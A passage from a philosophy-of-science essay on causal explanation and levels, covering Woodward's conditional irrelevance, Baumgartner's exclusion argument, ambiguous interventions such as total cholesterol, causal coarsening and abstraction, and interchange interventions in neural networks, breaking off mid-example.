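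Impossible cases don't seem to matter. Woodward asks us to imagine a world where little men push molecules around in accordance with the gas law. That possibility surely doesn't make the law a better explanation of the pressure in our own world. He thinks the Newtonian case seems important because it draws attention to the fact that some general features of quantum mechanics are enough to produce the gas law, and its other features make no difference.

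*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* adds that Weslake's main argument is circular. He says we should count abstraction as a virtue because doing so best explains how higher-level explanations can be deeper, but this assumes that they can be deeper, which is what a sceptic doubts. Weslake has some independent evidence, such as the chemist Roald Hoffmann's claim that rough qualitative models aid understanding in a way precise computations do not. But that might only show that chemists find the precise computations hard to follow.

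*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* also proposes that more information always improves an explanation. An explanation contains facts about the case and a rule that links them to the effect. The facts should be specific, because "the card was scarlet" is more informative than "the card was red". But the rule should be general, because "if the card is red, she pecks" implies "if the card is scarlet, she pecks" and covers crimson as well, which makes it more informative. The best explanation therefore combines a specific fact with a general rule, much as in Hitchcock's treatment of the picture hook. This accounts for many of the examples on both sides, including Putnam's peg, which supports general rules, and "he drank hemlock", which supports specific facts.

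Moving up a level sometimes makes a rule less informative. If "poison" just means whatever harms organisms, "poisons cause death" is less informative than "cyanide causes death". Beebee thought that wants defined only by their effects were unfit to be causes, and rules about such wants would be uninformative in the same way.

### The case for the full detail

Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that we can always add lower-level detail without making an explanation worse, and that the most we could say against the longer version is that it explains too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that any single carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most of them. This counts against replacing "smoking" with one of its components, but Sober could cite all the carcinogens and say which cases each explains.

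Interventionism seems to support Sober's conclusion, because it judges an explanation by how many what-if-things-had-been-different questions it answers. Franklin-Hall writes that higher-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by this standard. She means this as a criticism of interventionism, not as her own ranking, since many philosophers hope for a theory on which some higher-level explanations are best.

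Weslake, although he wants to defend the higher level, shows that its explanations contain no information about alternatives that the physical ones lack. Suppose we ask what the pressure would have been if the gas had been ten degrees warmer. Every way for the gas to be warmer is some arrangement of its molecules, and the laws of physics imply a pressure for each arrangement. If physicalism is true, any question in higher-level terms corresponds in this way to questions in physical terms.

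A detailed mechanism also lets us answer questions that the higher-level explanation does not. Franklin-Hall compares "pressing the accelerator makes the car speed up" with an account of the engine's parts and how they affect each other. A mechanic can use the account of the parts, but not the simpler explanation, to work out what would happen if, for instance, a blocked fuel line stopped the pedal from having its usual effect.

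### Why the higher level may be no worse

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, agrees with Weslake that physics leaves out no information about alternatives. But he denies that this makes the higher-level explanation inferior, because a detail improves an explanation only if the effect depends on it once we have taken the higher-level variables into account. He makes this precise with the idea of conditional irrelevance. Let U be a set of higher-level variables, L a set of lower-level ones, and E the effect. L is irrelevant to E *conditional on* U if:

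1. Some interventions on U change E.
2. Some interventions on L change E.
3. Once interventions have fixed the values of U, no further intervention on L that is consistent with those values changes E.

Take a mole of gas in a sealed, rigid container. Let E be its pressure, U its temperature, and L the positions and momenta of its molecules. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three momentum components, and there are about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so L contains about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Heating the gas raises the pressure, which satisfies the first condition. It does so by changing the momenta of the molecules, so changes to L can also change the pressure, which satisfies the second. If some molecules speed up and others slow down so that the temperature and average kinetic energy stay the same, the pressure does not change, to a very good approximation. This satisfies the third condition,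 so the temperature can replace all the numbers in L when explaining the pressure.

This is a stronger condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that different lower-level states can realize the same higher-level one. Two brain states might both realize a want for food and yet lead to different behaviour. So multiple realizability alone does not show that we can ignore which brain state is present.

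Woodward acknowledges that his third condition closely resembles what List and Menzies call realization-insensitivity. But they conclude that the lower-level state is not a cause, whereas his second condition guarantees that it *is* one by the standard of (M*). He claims only that we may explain the effect without mentioning that state. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he calls the use of higher-level variables in such cases "permissible" and does not say that a lower-level explanation would be worse.

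Like proportionality, irrelevance is relative to an effect. The temperature and pressure of a gas don't explain why one gas takes more heat to warm up than another; for that we need quantum mechanics. The exact shade of the card may be irrelevant to *whether* Sophie pecks but relevant to how quickly she does. In Franklin-Hall's car example, too, the position of the pedal may be all we need to know to predict whether a working car will speed up. But if we also want to cover cars with blocked fuel lines, the state of the fuel line makes a difference even when we know the position of the pedal, and the explanation that cites only the pedal really is worse.

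### When some of the detail still matters

Lower-level detail is rarely *completely* irrelevant. Even a gas has exceptional arrangements. If every molecule happened to be moving exactly parallel to the lid, for instance, the gas would at first put no pressure on the lid at all. Such arrangements have measure zero, which means roughly that they make up a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. Woodward therefore allows for several kinds of approximate irrelevance:

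- The third condition may hold for almost all lower-level states, or for those that are likely to occur.
- The higher-level variables may account for most of the variation in the effect, though not all of it.
- The details may matter only briefly, because rapid fluctuations soon settle down to a state that the higher-level variables describe.

The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff have pointed out how much science depends on most low-level details making little difference. Simple computer models reproduce the flow of real fluids even though they leave out most of what the particles do, and the details of the code matter little. If they mattered a lot, we would have what they call "model chaos", and an engineer would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer to predict how it moves. We want simpler models because of our own limitations, but whether any simple model works depends on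 what the world is like.

If the lower-level details matter too much to ignore, Woodward recommends adding them to the higher-level explanation rather than choosing a single level. Suppose two animals want food equally strongly, but one has a damaged nerve and walks to its bowl more slowly. Citing both the want and the nerve explains their speeds better than citing the want alone. Woodward expects psychology to contain many cases where facts about the brain make a difference even given the psychological facts. He doubts that adding fundamental physics would improve the explanation further.

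Philosophers can still disagree about which details an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model predicts the shape of the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. It implies that, given the voltage across the cell's membrane, further details about individual molecules make no difference to the pulse's shape. Woodward takes this as a good example of conditional irrelevance. Carl Craver, who studies explanation in neuroscience, considers the model only a sketch because it doesn't specify how the channels in the membrane open and close. Part of the disagreement seems to be about which effect is being explained. The molecular details are necessary for explaining how the channels work, but may be unnecessary for explaining the shape of the pulse.

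### Derivable in principle or actually displayed

Conditional irrelevance supports the view that the two levels explain equally well. Woodward argues that we should often prefer the higher one by relying on his rule that an explanation gets credit only for the answers someone can read off it. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows from fundamental physics, pointing this out doesn't explain a crash. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. He had helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs the electrons involved, so in one sense he already had the answer. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for working out what superconductivity depends on.

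Woodward therefore applies (P*), his rule for preferring the fuller account of what an effect depends on, only to explanations that we can produce. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* concludes from this that in practice the preferred explanation is always a higher-level one, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a pigeon or a market.

One might suspect that Woodward favours higher-level explanations only because he excludes their lower-level rivals from the comparison. He replies that we have no reliable intuitions about whether we would prefer a particle-by-particle explanation of the stock market if we could have one. He also thinks the opposing argument proves too much. A complete physics of the stock market would presumably *predict* better than any economic theory, but economists can still sensibly judge their own theories by how well they predict.

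This defence is reasonable for markets, but it doesn't apply to a system whose complete mechanism someone can write down and run on a computer. The lower-level explanation may then be available, and Woodward loses his reason for preferring the higher level. His argument that the two explanations are equally good is unaffected, because conditional irrelevance depends only on how the system works. He says the higher-level explanation would be no worse even if we could construct the lower-level one. It remains open whether writing a mechanism down and running it is enough to show what its behaviour depends on.

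### A mechanism small enough to write out

Suppose a programmer builds a simulated Sophie. The program takes one of eight shades as its input, together with whether the bird is wearing a blindfold, and its output is either *peck* or *no peck*. After running it on every combination, the programmer has this table:

| Shade | Blindfold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| blue | off | no peck |
| blue | on | no peck |
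| crimson | off | peck |
| crimson | on | no peck |
| cyan | off | no peck |
| cyan | on | no peck |
| green | off | no peck |
| green | on | no peck |
| maroon | off | peck |
| maroon | on | no peck |
| ruby | off | peck |
| ruby | on | no peck |
| scarlet | off | peck |
| scarlet | on | no peck |
| yellow | off | no peck |
| yellow | on | no peck |

The table lists what this bird would do in any situation the program covers. By Woodward's standard, it shows the full pattern of dependence and satisfies (P*) as well as any higher-level explanation could.

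The table also shows that the exact shade is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that changing it has no effect once we fix whether the card is red and whether the blindfold is on. Shade does make a difference when redness can vary, since changing scarlet to blue with the blindfold off stops the pecking. But if we sort the rows into four groups by redness and blindfold, all four rows in each group have the same result. The whole table therefore reduces to the rule that she pecks if the card is red and the blindfold is off.

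The rule adds no information about what the bird would do beyond what is in the table, as Weslake's argument predicts. Conversely, someone who has the rule and knows which of the eight shades are red can reconstruct all sixteen rows. Weslake would call knowledge of which shades are red "taxonomic" information. He does not count it as part of the explanation, because it concerns how two vocabularies are related and not what would happen under different conditions. So the two explanations are equally good for this bird, and the only reason to prefer the rule is that it is shorter.

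The existence of such a rule is still a substantive fact about the program. The results column can be filled in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, and all four rows in each group agree in only 2⁴ = 16 of them. For nearly all the other possible birds, we could produce a complete table just as easily, but we could not replace it with a rule about redness and blindfolds. This is why Woodward thinks that saying higher-level behaviour is derivable from a mechanism tells us so little. The behaviour is derivable whether a few higher-level variables are enough or every detail matters.

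The programmer could have had the program without knowing any of this. We should separate three things that "knowing the mechanism" can mean:

- **Having the rules.** The programmer has the text of the program, as Feynman had quantum electrodynamics. The answers follow from it, but the programmer may not have worked any of them out.
- **Being able to simulate.** The programmer can run the program on a scarlet card and find that the bird pecks. This supplies one row of the table. It does not reveal whether the bird pecked because the card was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was a card.
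- **Displaying what the outcome depends on.** The programmer has compared enough cases, or has proved enough from the text of the program, to say which changes would alter the result and which would not.

The higher-level explanation adds something for a person who has only the rules or a simulator, but nothing once they have the full table and have noticed the pattern in it.

Few mechanisms have a table that anyone could write out. Suppose a second simulated bird looks at a grid of 100 squares, each black or white, and pecks if more than half are black. The program might be only a few lines long, and a computer could run it on any grid in an instant. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids, or about 10³⁰, and a printer that produced a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the table. In practice, the only way to show what this bird's pecking depends on is to describe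 the grids more coarsely, by the number of black squares. A programmer who sees that the program counts the black squares and ignores their positions can prove, without running it, that the positions don't affect the pecking.

Woodward's reason for preferring the higher level therefore stops applying only for mechanisms as small as the first bird's. The programmer knows the second bird's whole mechanism and can run it at will, but still needs the higher-level description to explain what the bird does.

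This conclusion relies on Woodward's requirement that people be able to read the pattern off an explanation. That requirement fits awkwardly with his claim that someone can exhibit a derivation even if no human can follow it, just as a computer might produce a valid proof too long for anyone to check. By that standard, a finished table of 10³⁰ rows would display everything, although nobody could find the pattern by reading it. If explanations should guide people's inquiries, as Woodward also says, the readability requirement seems the better of the two to keep. But then the advantage of the higher level depends partly on the reader, and a reader with a much larger memory than ours would need the higher level less often.

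## Can anyone intervene on a higher-level property?

Woodward's criterion (M*) and his idea of conditional irrelevance both assume that someone could intervene on a higher-level variable, such as the redness of a card, the temperature of a gas or what an animal wants. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's own definition of an intervention makes this impossible. If he is right, interventionism supplies a new argument against mental causes instead of protecting them from Kim's exclusion argument.

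### No way to change the want alone

An intervention on X must leave the other causes of Y as they were, unless they lie on the path from X to Y. This is why nobody may rattle a tin of grain while swapping Sophie's card. Suppose again that an animal walks to its bowl because it wants food. Let M be the want, P the neural state that realizes it, and B the walking. The argument that Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, presents runs as follows:

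1. If M causes B, it must be possible to change M without changing any cause of B that lies off the path from M to B.
2. M supervenes on P but is not identical to it.
3. P causes B.
4. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so M does not cause P and P does not cause M. P therefore has its own path to B, which does not go through M.
5. So if M causes B, it must be possible to change M and leave P alone.
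6. But M cannot change unless P changes too, because M supervenes on P.
7. Therefore M does not cause B.

This argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. P has to be a cause of the walking, but not a sufficient one. The argument also doesn't assume that overdetermination is rare, and interventionism allows it to be systematic. Suppose that whenever neuron A fires it sets off neurons B and C, either of which is enough to make neuron D fire. An experimenter can keep C silent and switch B on and off, and D will switch on and off with it. The same works for C with B silent, so both count as causes of D. An experimenter can't separate a want from its realizer in this way.

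Leaving P out of the causal model doesn't help, because Woodward's definition of an intervention refers to all the causes of the effect, whether or not the model includes them.

The argument also applies beyond minds. Nobody can change a card from red to blue without changing its exact shade, and the shade passes (M*) as a cause of Sophie's pecking. The card's redness would therefore not be a cause of the peck. Baumgartner does not accept such conclusions, and in a second paper, *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010), takes the argument to show that one of its premises is false. Either interventionists must revise their theory, or higher-level properties are reducible to lower-level ones.

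He also grants that the ordinary idea of an intervention is less strict than Woodward's. For example, Shamus believes that speculative assets promise high profits, and his arm moves towards the phone to call his banker. If we tell him about the credit crunch, his muscles relax. Most people would say that we intervened on his belief. By Woodward's definition we did not, because the news also changed the state of his brain, which is another cause of the movement.

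### Exempting the realizer

One could avoid the conclusion by denying that a causal claim is false just because the intervention it requires is impossible. Woodward wrote in 2008 that such a claim has no clear meaning. Baumgartner replies that "the want caused the walking" would then be meaningless, or at best a claim that interventionism cannot assess. Neither result helps someone who thinks the claim is true.

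A better response is to change what an experimenter must hold fixed. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that to find out whether M causes B, we should hold fixed the common causes of M and B, but not the realizer of M. Otherwise we would have to compare an animal that has both P and M with one that has P but lacks M, and there cannot be such an animal. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, likewise blames exclusion arguments on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. In the form that Baumgartner gives it, the amended definition is:

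X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed, except those on a causal path from X to Y *and those in the supervenience base of X*.

The same exception applies to the definition of an intervention. Feeding the animal now counts as an intervention on its want, even though it also changes the neurons, as long as it doesn't affect the walking in some other way, such as by making the animal sleepy.

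*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) gives a reason for this exception, which might otherwise seem ad hoc. The realizer of X is not a confounder, meaning a separate influence that an experimenter might mistake for the influence of X. The rattling tin is a confounder, and we can deal with it by swapping the cards quietly, but we cannot change a card from red to blue while keeping its shade. An intervention on a higher-level variable therefore changes its realizer at the same time, to one that fits the new value.

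Scientific practice also supports the exception. To test their model of the nerve impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that imposes a chosen voltage across a neuron's membrane and overrides the ion channels that would normally alter it. They could then see how the channels responded. Woodward regards this as a clear case of a property of the whole membrane affecting its parts. He thinks two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other if any value of one can occur with any value of the other, and the voltage and the channels meet this condition. (A want and its realizer do not, so neither can cause the other, but both can still cause the walking.) The clamp presumably also rearranged the electric charges that realize the voltage, but it would be odd to treat that as a flaw in the experiment.

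Baumgartner objects that the amended definition makes the evidence too weak. Suppose we feed the animal and it stays where it is. The want and the neural state may both have been causes of its walking, or only the neural state may have been. Every intervention on the want that the new definition allows also changes the neural state, so we could not tell these hypotheses apart by experiment. Under the definition, the want still counts as a cause, which Baumgartner considers begging the question. He adds that the definition conflicts with Woodward's slogan, "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations".

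A defender of the amendment could use the same slogan to reply that two hypotheses that agree about every possible intervention do not describe different causal facts. The reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who shares Kim's view that causes produce their effects. Experiments can show that a want is not a cause, for example if the animal walks to its bowl just as often after a large meal. They can also show whether the walking changes when the same want has a different realizer. But they can't show that the want contributes anything beyond what its realizer does, so Shapiro and Sober were too optimistic if they hoped to settle the dispute with Kim by experiment.

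### Attempts to keep the original rules

Lei Zhong still requires us to hold the other variables fixed, but allows us to hold the actual realizer fixed as *absent*. Suppose Sophie has pecked at a scarlet card. To test whether redness is a cause, we make sure the card is not scarlet and change it from crimson to blue. She stops pecking, so redness is a cause. To test scarlet, we keep the card red and change it from scarlet to crimson. She goes on pecking, so scarlet is not a cause. On this approach, a property and its realizer are never both causes of the same effect, so it has the same trouble with the example of Socrates and the hemlock as other strict versions of proportionality.

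Zhong's method also fails when there are more variables. Suppose scarlet and crimson are the only shades of red, and red, scarlet and crimson each have their own variable. Fixing any two of these variables also fixes the third, so we can't test any of them. Zhong suggests letting a variable change if the property it stands for is not actually present. That would help here, since a scarlet card isn't crimson, but not when all the properties are present together.

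Alexander Gebharter revived the exclusion argument in 2017 with causal Bayesian networks, the diagrams of variables and arrows on which interventionists rely. These diagrams follow two rules. Once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects, and a diagram should contain no unnecessary arrows. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, explain why the rules mislead us if we apply them unchanged to two levels at once. A person's psychology and brain state are correlated, so the rules could require one to cause the other, although they are not separate in space and time and nobody can manipulate them individually.

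Gebharter therefore lets an arrow stand for either causation or supervenience. Once we know that Sophie's card is scarlet, learning that it is red tells us nothing more about whether she will peck, so an arrow from redness to pecking seems unnecessary. But learning that the card is scarlet also tells us nothing more once we know that it is red, at least for an effect as coarse as whether she pecks. A diagram in which the shade fixes the redness and the redness causes the peck obeys both rules, and so does one in which the shade causes the peck directly, so the rules alone don't favour the lower level.

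Stern and Eva themselves object that Gebharter relies on hidden premises about which variables belong in the same diagram and how diagrams relate to causation. They develop a theory of causal inference for systems with several levels, and argue that it makes interventionism compatible with non-reductive physicalism.

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) describe a system in which a feedback controller adjusts lower-level states until they satisfy certain higher-level equations. An intervention can change these equations while the lower-level dynamics stay fixed. However, Baumgartner's argument concerns lower-level *states*, not the laws that govern them. Any physical controller has to store the current equations somewhere, and changing the equations would change the state of whatever stores them.

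The amended definition therefore seems the best option for an interventionist. But it leads to a practical difficulty, because more than one change to the realizer would usually fit the new higher-level value.

### The same change, made in two ways

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used cholesterol to illustrate the difficulty in 2004. In their example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which increases the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which reduces it. The effect of raising total cholesterol on that risk therefore depends on how much each kind changes.

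We can see the problem by inventing some numbers. Let the risk score be

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

and suppose a patient starts with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50. We can raise the total by 40 in two ways:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 50 | 170 | 190 |
| Raise LDL by 40 | 160 | 50 | 210 | 270 |
| Raise HDL by 40 | 120 | 90 | 210 | 150 |

The total rises from 170 to 210 in both cases, but the risk score goes up by 80 in one and down by 40 in the other. Mixtures fall in between. If x of the extra 40 is LDL and the rest is HDL, the score changes by 2x − (40 − x) = 3x − 40, which is zero when x is about 13. So raising the total by 40 has no single effect on the score.

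Holding something else fixed doesn't give us one, because the direction of the effect depends on what we hold fixed. Since HDL is the total minus LDL, we can rewrite the formula as risk = 3 × LDL − total, so with LDL fixed, a higher total means a *lower* risk. We can also write it as risk = 2 × total − 3 × HDL, so with HDL fixed, a higher total means a *higher* risk. If we hold both fixed, as Zhong's rule would require, the total can't change at all. Zhong's exception for absent properties doesn't help, because the patient has both kinds of cholesterol.

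Total cholesterol still passes (M*), which asks only that *some* intervention on it would change the risk. This is where Woodward's stricter criterion becomes useful:

(M**) X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if there are two values of X such that *every* intervention in B that changes X from one to the other produces the same change in Y.

Total cholesterol fails (M**), as SCARLET did, because different ways of making the same change have different results. RED passes because every change from a red card to one that isn't red stops the pecking.

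In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward applies a similar requirement to higher-level causes. X causes Y only if all or nearly all the realizers of a given value of X lead to the same value of Y, or the same probabilities for Y. By this standard total cholesterol does not cause heart disease in the example, although by (M*) it does. A doctor who learned only that total cholesterol causes heart disease would not know whether to raise it or lower it, so the stricter standard is more useful to them.

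However, passing (M**) doesn't make a variable a good choice. Franklin-Hall's scarlet-or-cyan variable passes too, because there is only one way to change it.

### Determinate intervention effects

An intervention on a higher-level variable is ambiguous if it doesn't specify which realizer will result. Its effect can be determinate all the same. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* makes this the central idea in an account of proportionality that draws on Yablo. Let L be a lower-level variable, and let each value x of the higher-level variable X group together several values of L. The effect of setting X to x is determinate if

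P(Y | do(L = l)) is the same for every l that realizes x.

"Set the card to red" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a shade, but its effect is determinate because Sophie pecks with probability 1 at scarlet, crimson and every other shade of red. "Set total cholesterol to 210" is also ambiguous, and its effect is not determinate, because LDL of 160 with HDL of 50 gives a different risk from LDL of 120 with HDL of 90.

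Because the definition uses probabilities, it also covers effects that are never certain. If every shade of red made Sophie peck 80 percent of the time, redness would still have a determinate effect. If scarlet made her peck 95 percent of the time and crimson 65 percent, redness would not have a determinate effect, even if she pecked at 80 percent of the red cards in one experiment. That average would depend on how many cards of each shade the experimenter used.

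When the effect is determinate, the higher-level causal claim is also strictly more informative than the lower-level one, just as a rule about red cards is more informative than a rule about scarlet ones. A claim about total cholesterol lacks this advantage, because no general rule about how total cholesterol affects the risk holds for all its realizers.

### Which actions are available?

A higher-level variable can be ambiguous in principle and still work well in practice. Suppose that the only way to change our invented patient's cholesterol is a diet that always adds three units of LDL for every unit of HDL. Raising the total by 40 then means 30 more LDL and 10 more HDL, and the risk score always goes up by 50. For a clinic that offers only this diet, total cholesterol has a systematic effect on the risk score. It no longer does once the clinic starts to prescribe a drug that raises HDL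 alone, because the same rise in total cholesterol can then change the score by different amounts.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, find the same problem in many everyday variables. A day has only 24 hours, so nobody can exercise more without doing less of something else, and the effect on their health may depend on whether the extra hour comes out of work or sleep. The person's intention is an unreliable test of whether a change counts as an intervention on exercise, because people don't always understand their own motives. Similarly, many policies can change gross national product, and economists may ask how it affects employment without saying which policy they have in mind.

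Observation can hide the ambiguity in a claim such as "today's air temperature affects tomorrow's". The temperature right next to a sensor is normally close to the regional average, so a forecaster can use the two almost interchangeably. But warming a small box of air around the sensor would have a negligible effect on tomorrow's weather, whereas warming the whole region would have a large one.

One could avoid these problems by talking only about the actions, such as the diet and the drug, and never about the variables they change. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think this gives up on understanding what happens inside the system. They propose instead to start with a set of elementary actions, each treated as an intervention on only one variable. The choice of these actions then defines which variables cause which.

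Even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on this choice. A firm might have one shop in the north and one in the south. In the north, each extra £100 of advertising brings in 10 more customers. In the south, extra advertising has no effect, but the manager raises the advertising budget by £100 for every 10 extra customers. Head office sees only the average advertising budget and the average number of customers across the two shops.

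| Action | Average advertising | Average customers |
|---|---|---|
| North: spend £200 more on advertising | up £100 | up 10 |
| North: bring in 20 customers by coach | no change | up 10 |
| South: spend £200 more on advertising | up £100 | no change |
| South: bring in 20 customers by coach | up £100 | up 10 |

If head office can act only in the north, it will find that average advertising affects average customers and not the reverse, while if it can act only in the south, it will find that average customers affect average advertising and not the reverse. Each finding is correct about the shop concerned. But if head office can act in both, "raise average advertising by £100" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol by 40", because it could raise the average number of customers by 10 or not at all. The two averages then have no determinate effect on each other, even though what happens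 in each shop is unambiguous.

### What a higher-level variable needs

For interventions on a higher-level variable X to have systematic effects on Y, at least two conditions seem necessary:

- Some available action changes X, and affects Y only by way of X and its realizers.
- For each value of X, all the realizers that the available actions could produce lead to the same value of Y, or to the same probabilities for Y.

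Both conditions may hold only approximately. Woodward suspects that a good higher-level variable also needs a kind of coherence, though he doesn't know how to define it precisely. For example, putting a gas in a heat bath affects its molecules in a coordinated way. A variable describing an arbitrary collection of scattered molecules might meet the other conditions, but no ordinary instrument could measure or change it.

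The second condition depends on the effect as well as on the actions. In the example, total cholesterol has no determinate effect on heart disease, but it does have one on the reading of a test that measures only the total. The condition is also easier to meet when fewer actions are available, but then we can conclude less from the results. A clinic that has only used one diet may predict risk very well from total cholesterol and still not know what a new drug will do.

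## Can the right level be calculated?

The examples so far started with a candidate cause, such as "red", "temperature" or "want", and asked whether it was at the right level. A neuroscientist with recordings from a hundred neurons may have no such candidate. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate which fine-grained states belong together, or at least to test a proposed grouping with a formula. Their methods work, but each requires the user to supply something that affects the answer.

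### Grouping states by their effects

One simple rule is to put two states of the cause in the same group if they have the same effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, make this rule precise. Two fine-grained states i₁ and i₂ belong together if and only if

P(j | do(i₁)) = P(j | do(i₂)) for every fine-grained outcome j.

If Sophie pecks at every shade of red and at nothing else, this rule groups scarlet with crimson and blue with green, without anyone having to supply the word "red". Any finer grouping would separate shades that have the same effect, and any coarser one would mix shades that have different effects. Outcomes can be grouped in a similar way: two belong together if they are equally likely as each other whatever the state of the cause. The user therefore doesn't have to specify a coarse effect in advance.

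Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar in the image makes half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The two mechanisms are independent, which gives these probabilities:

| Image | Neither | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
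| no bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horizontal bar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| vertical bar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The other half of the neurons ignore the images and fall into a rhythm of their own half the time. The algorithm's input was 10,000 noisy images and the recording that followed each one, with the neurons in shuffled order. It has five steps:

1. Estimate how probable each recording would be after each image.
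2. Arrange these estimates in a grid with a row for each image and a column for each recording.
3. Group similar rows and similar columns, allowing too many groups rather than too few.
4. Calculate how probable each group of recordings is after each group of images, and merge groups with nearly the same probabilities.
5. Train a classifier to assign new images and recordings to the groups.

The result was four groups of images and four of recordings, with probabilities close to those in the table. A program that grouped similar-looking recordings would have split each true group in two, according to whether the irrelevant neurons were in rhythm.

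Someone who cares only about the pulse can use a coarser description that sorts the images into two groups, those with a horizontal bar and those without. A second algorithm finds all such simplifications by trying every way of grouping the effects. There are 15 ways to group four kinds of effect, but more than 100,000 ways to group ten.

### Saving experiments

Experiments are expensive, and observation alone can mislead. Suppose Sophie's trainer tends to show her the cyan card just before meals, when Sophie pecks at anything. An observer would see her peck at cyan more often than at blue, although swapping one colour for the other would make no difference. Grouping the shades by how often the observer sees her peck at them would give three groups: the reds, cyan, and everything else.

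Under the causal coarsening theorem, the true causal groups can almost always be formed by merging the observed groups, without splitting any of them. The trainer therefore needs to test only one card from each observed group, so three tests are enough for eight shades. The trainer holds up a cyan card at a random time and finds that it has the same effect as a blue one, so those two groups merge.

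The theorem has exceptions because a confounder could exactly cancel a real difference. If Sophie really pecked less at cyan than at blue, hunger before meals might raise her pecking at cyan by just enough to hide the difference. Systems with such an exact coincidence have measure zero among those that fit the observations. With limited data, though, a near-coincidence could be just as misleading.

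The grouping rule is also very strict. If Sophie pecked at scarlet 95 percent of the time and at crimson 94 percent, the two would belong to different groups. In practice someone must decide how close the probabilities need to be, and Chalupka and colleagues suggest that the final merging is often best done by hand. They also accept that some systems may have no groups much coarser than the original states. Whether a useful higher level exists is then an empirical question, as Woodward thinks it should be.

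The rule does not require cohesion either. For the pigeon trained on red and yellow, it puts the two colours in one group, which suits someone who wants to stop the pecking.

### Checking that two models agree

A scientist who already has a coarse model can ask whether it is consistent with a finer one. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and co-authors proposed a test, which they called exact transformation. It uses one map, τ, to translate fine-grained states into coarse ones, and another, ω, to translate interventions. The coarse model passes if, for every permitted intervention i,

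τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

In other words, intervening and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening and then intervening. If we set Sophie's card to crimson in the fine model, she pecks, and the coarse description of the result is "red, peck". If we first translate "set the card to crimson" into "set the card to red" and then run the coarse model, we also get "red, peck". The two orders agree for every other shade too, so the model with RED meets the condition.

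Zhang (2024) writes in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* that total cholesterol was Rubenstein and co-authors' motivating example. In the previous section's example, raising LDL and raising HDL gave the same total but different risk scores. A coarse model that uses only the total gives one risk score for each total, so it cannot match both. It can pass the test if we permit only one of the two interventions, but then whether it passes depends on which interventions we permit.

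Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019. Rubenstein and co-authors had required only that some suitable ω exist. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ, so nobody can choose a convenient translation of the interventions. In their strictest version, each coarse variable also summarises its own set of fine-grained variables, with no overlap between sets, and the coarse model must give the right result for every intervention on its variables.

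Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that we can reach any coarse model of this strict kind in three steps: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a single variable. They illustrate merging values with Yablo's pigeon.

### Interchange interventions

These tests are especially useful for artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. An experimenter can read and change every number in a network, yet may not know what procedure the network follows. The usual test of a hypothesis about the procedure is an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

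The network below is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1, and has to decide whether the two pairs are alike in the following sense: the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Its first layer has four neurons:

- a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- b₁ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and b₂ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

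Let a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂. Later layers calculate |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b, and the answer is "no" if this is positive and "yes" otherwise.

The hypothesis is that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, with a₁ and a₂ together recording whether the first pair matches. We can test it like this:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so a = 0 and b = 1. The final calculation gives 0.01, so the answer is "no".
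2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0. The first pair differs, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.
3. Go back to the first input, but replace a₁ and a₂ with the values from step 2. Now a = 1 and b = 1, the calculation gives −1.98, and the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same change in the hypothesised procedure. Replacing "the first pair matches" with "the first pair differs" means that neither pair matches, so the answer is also "yes".

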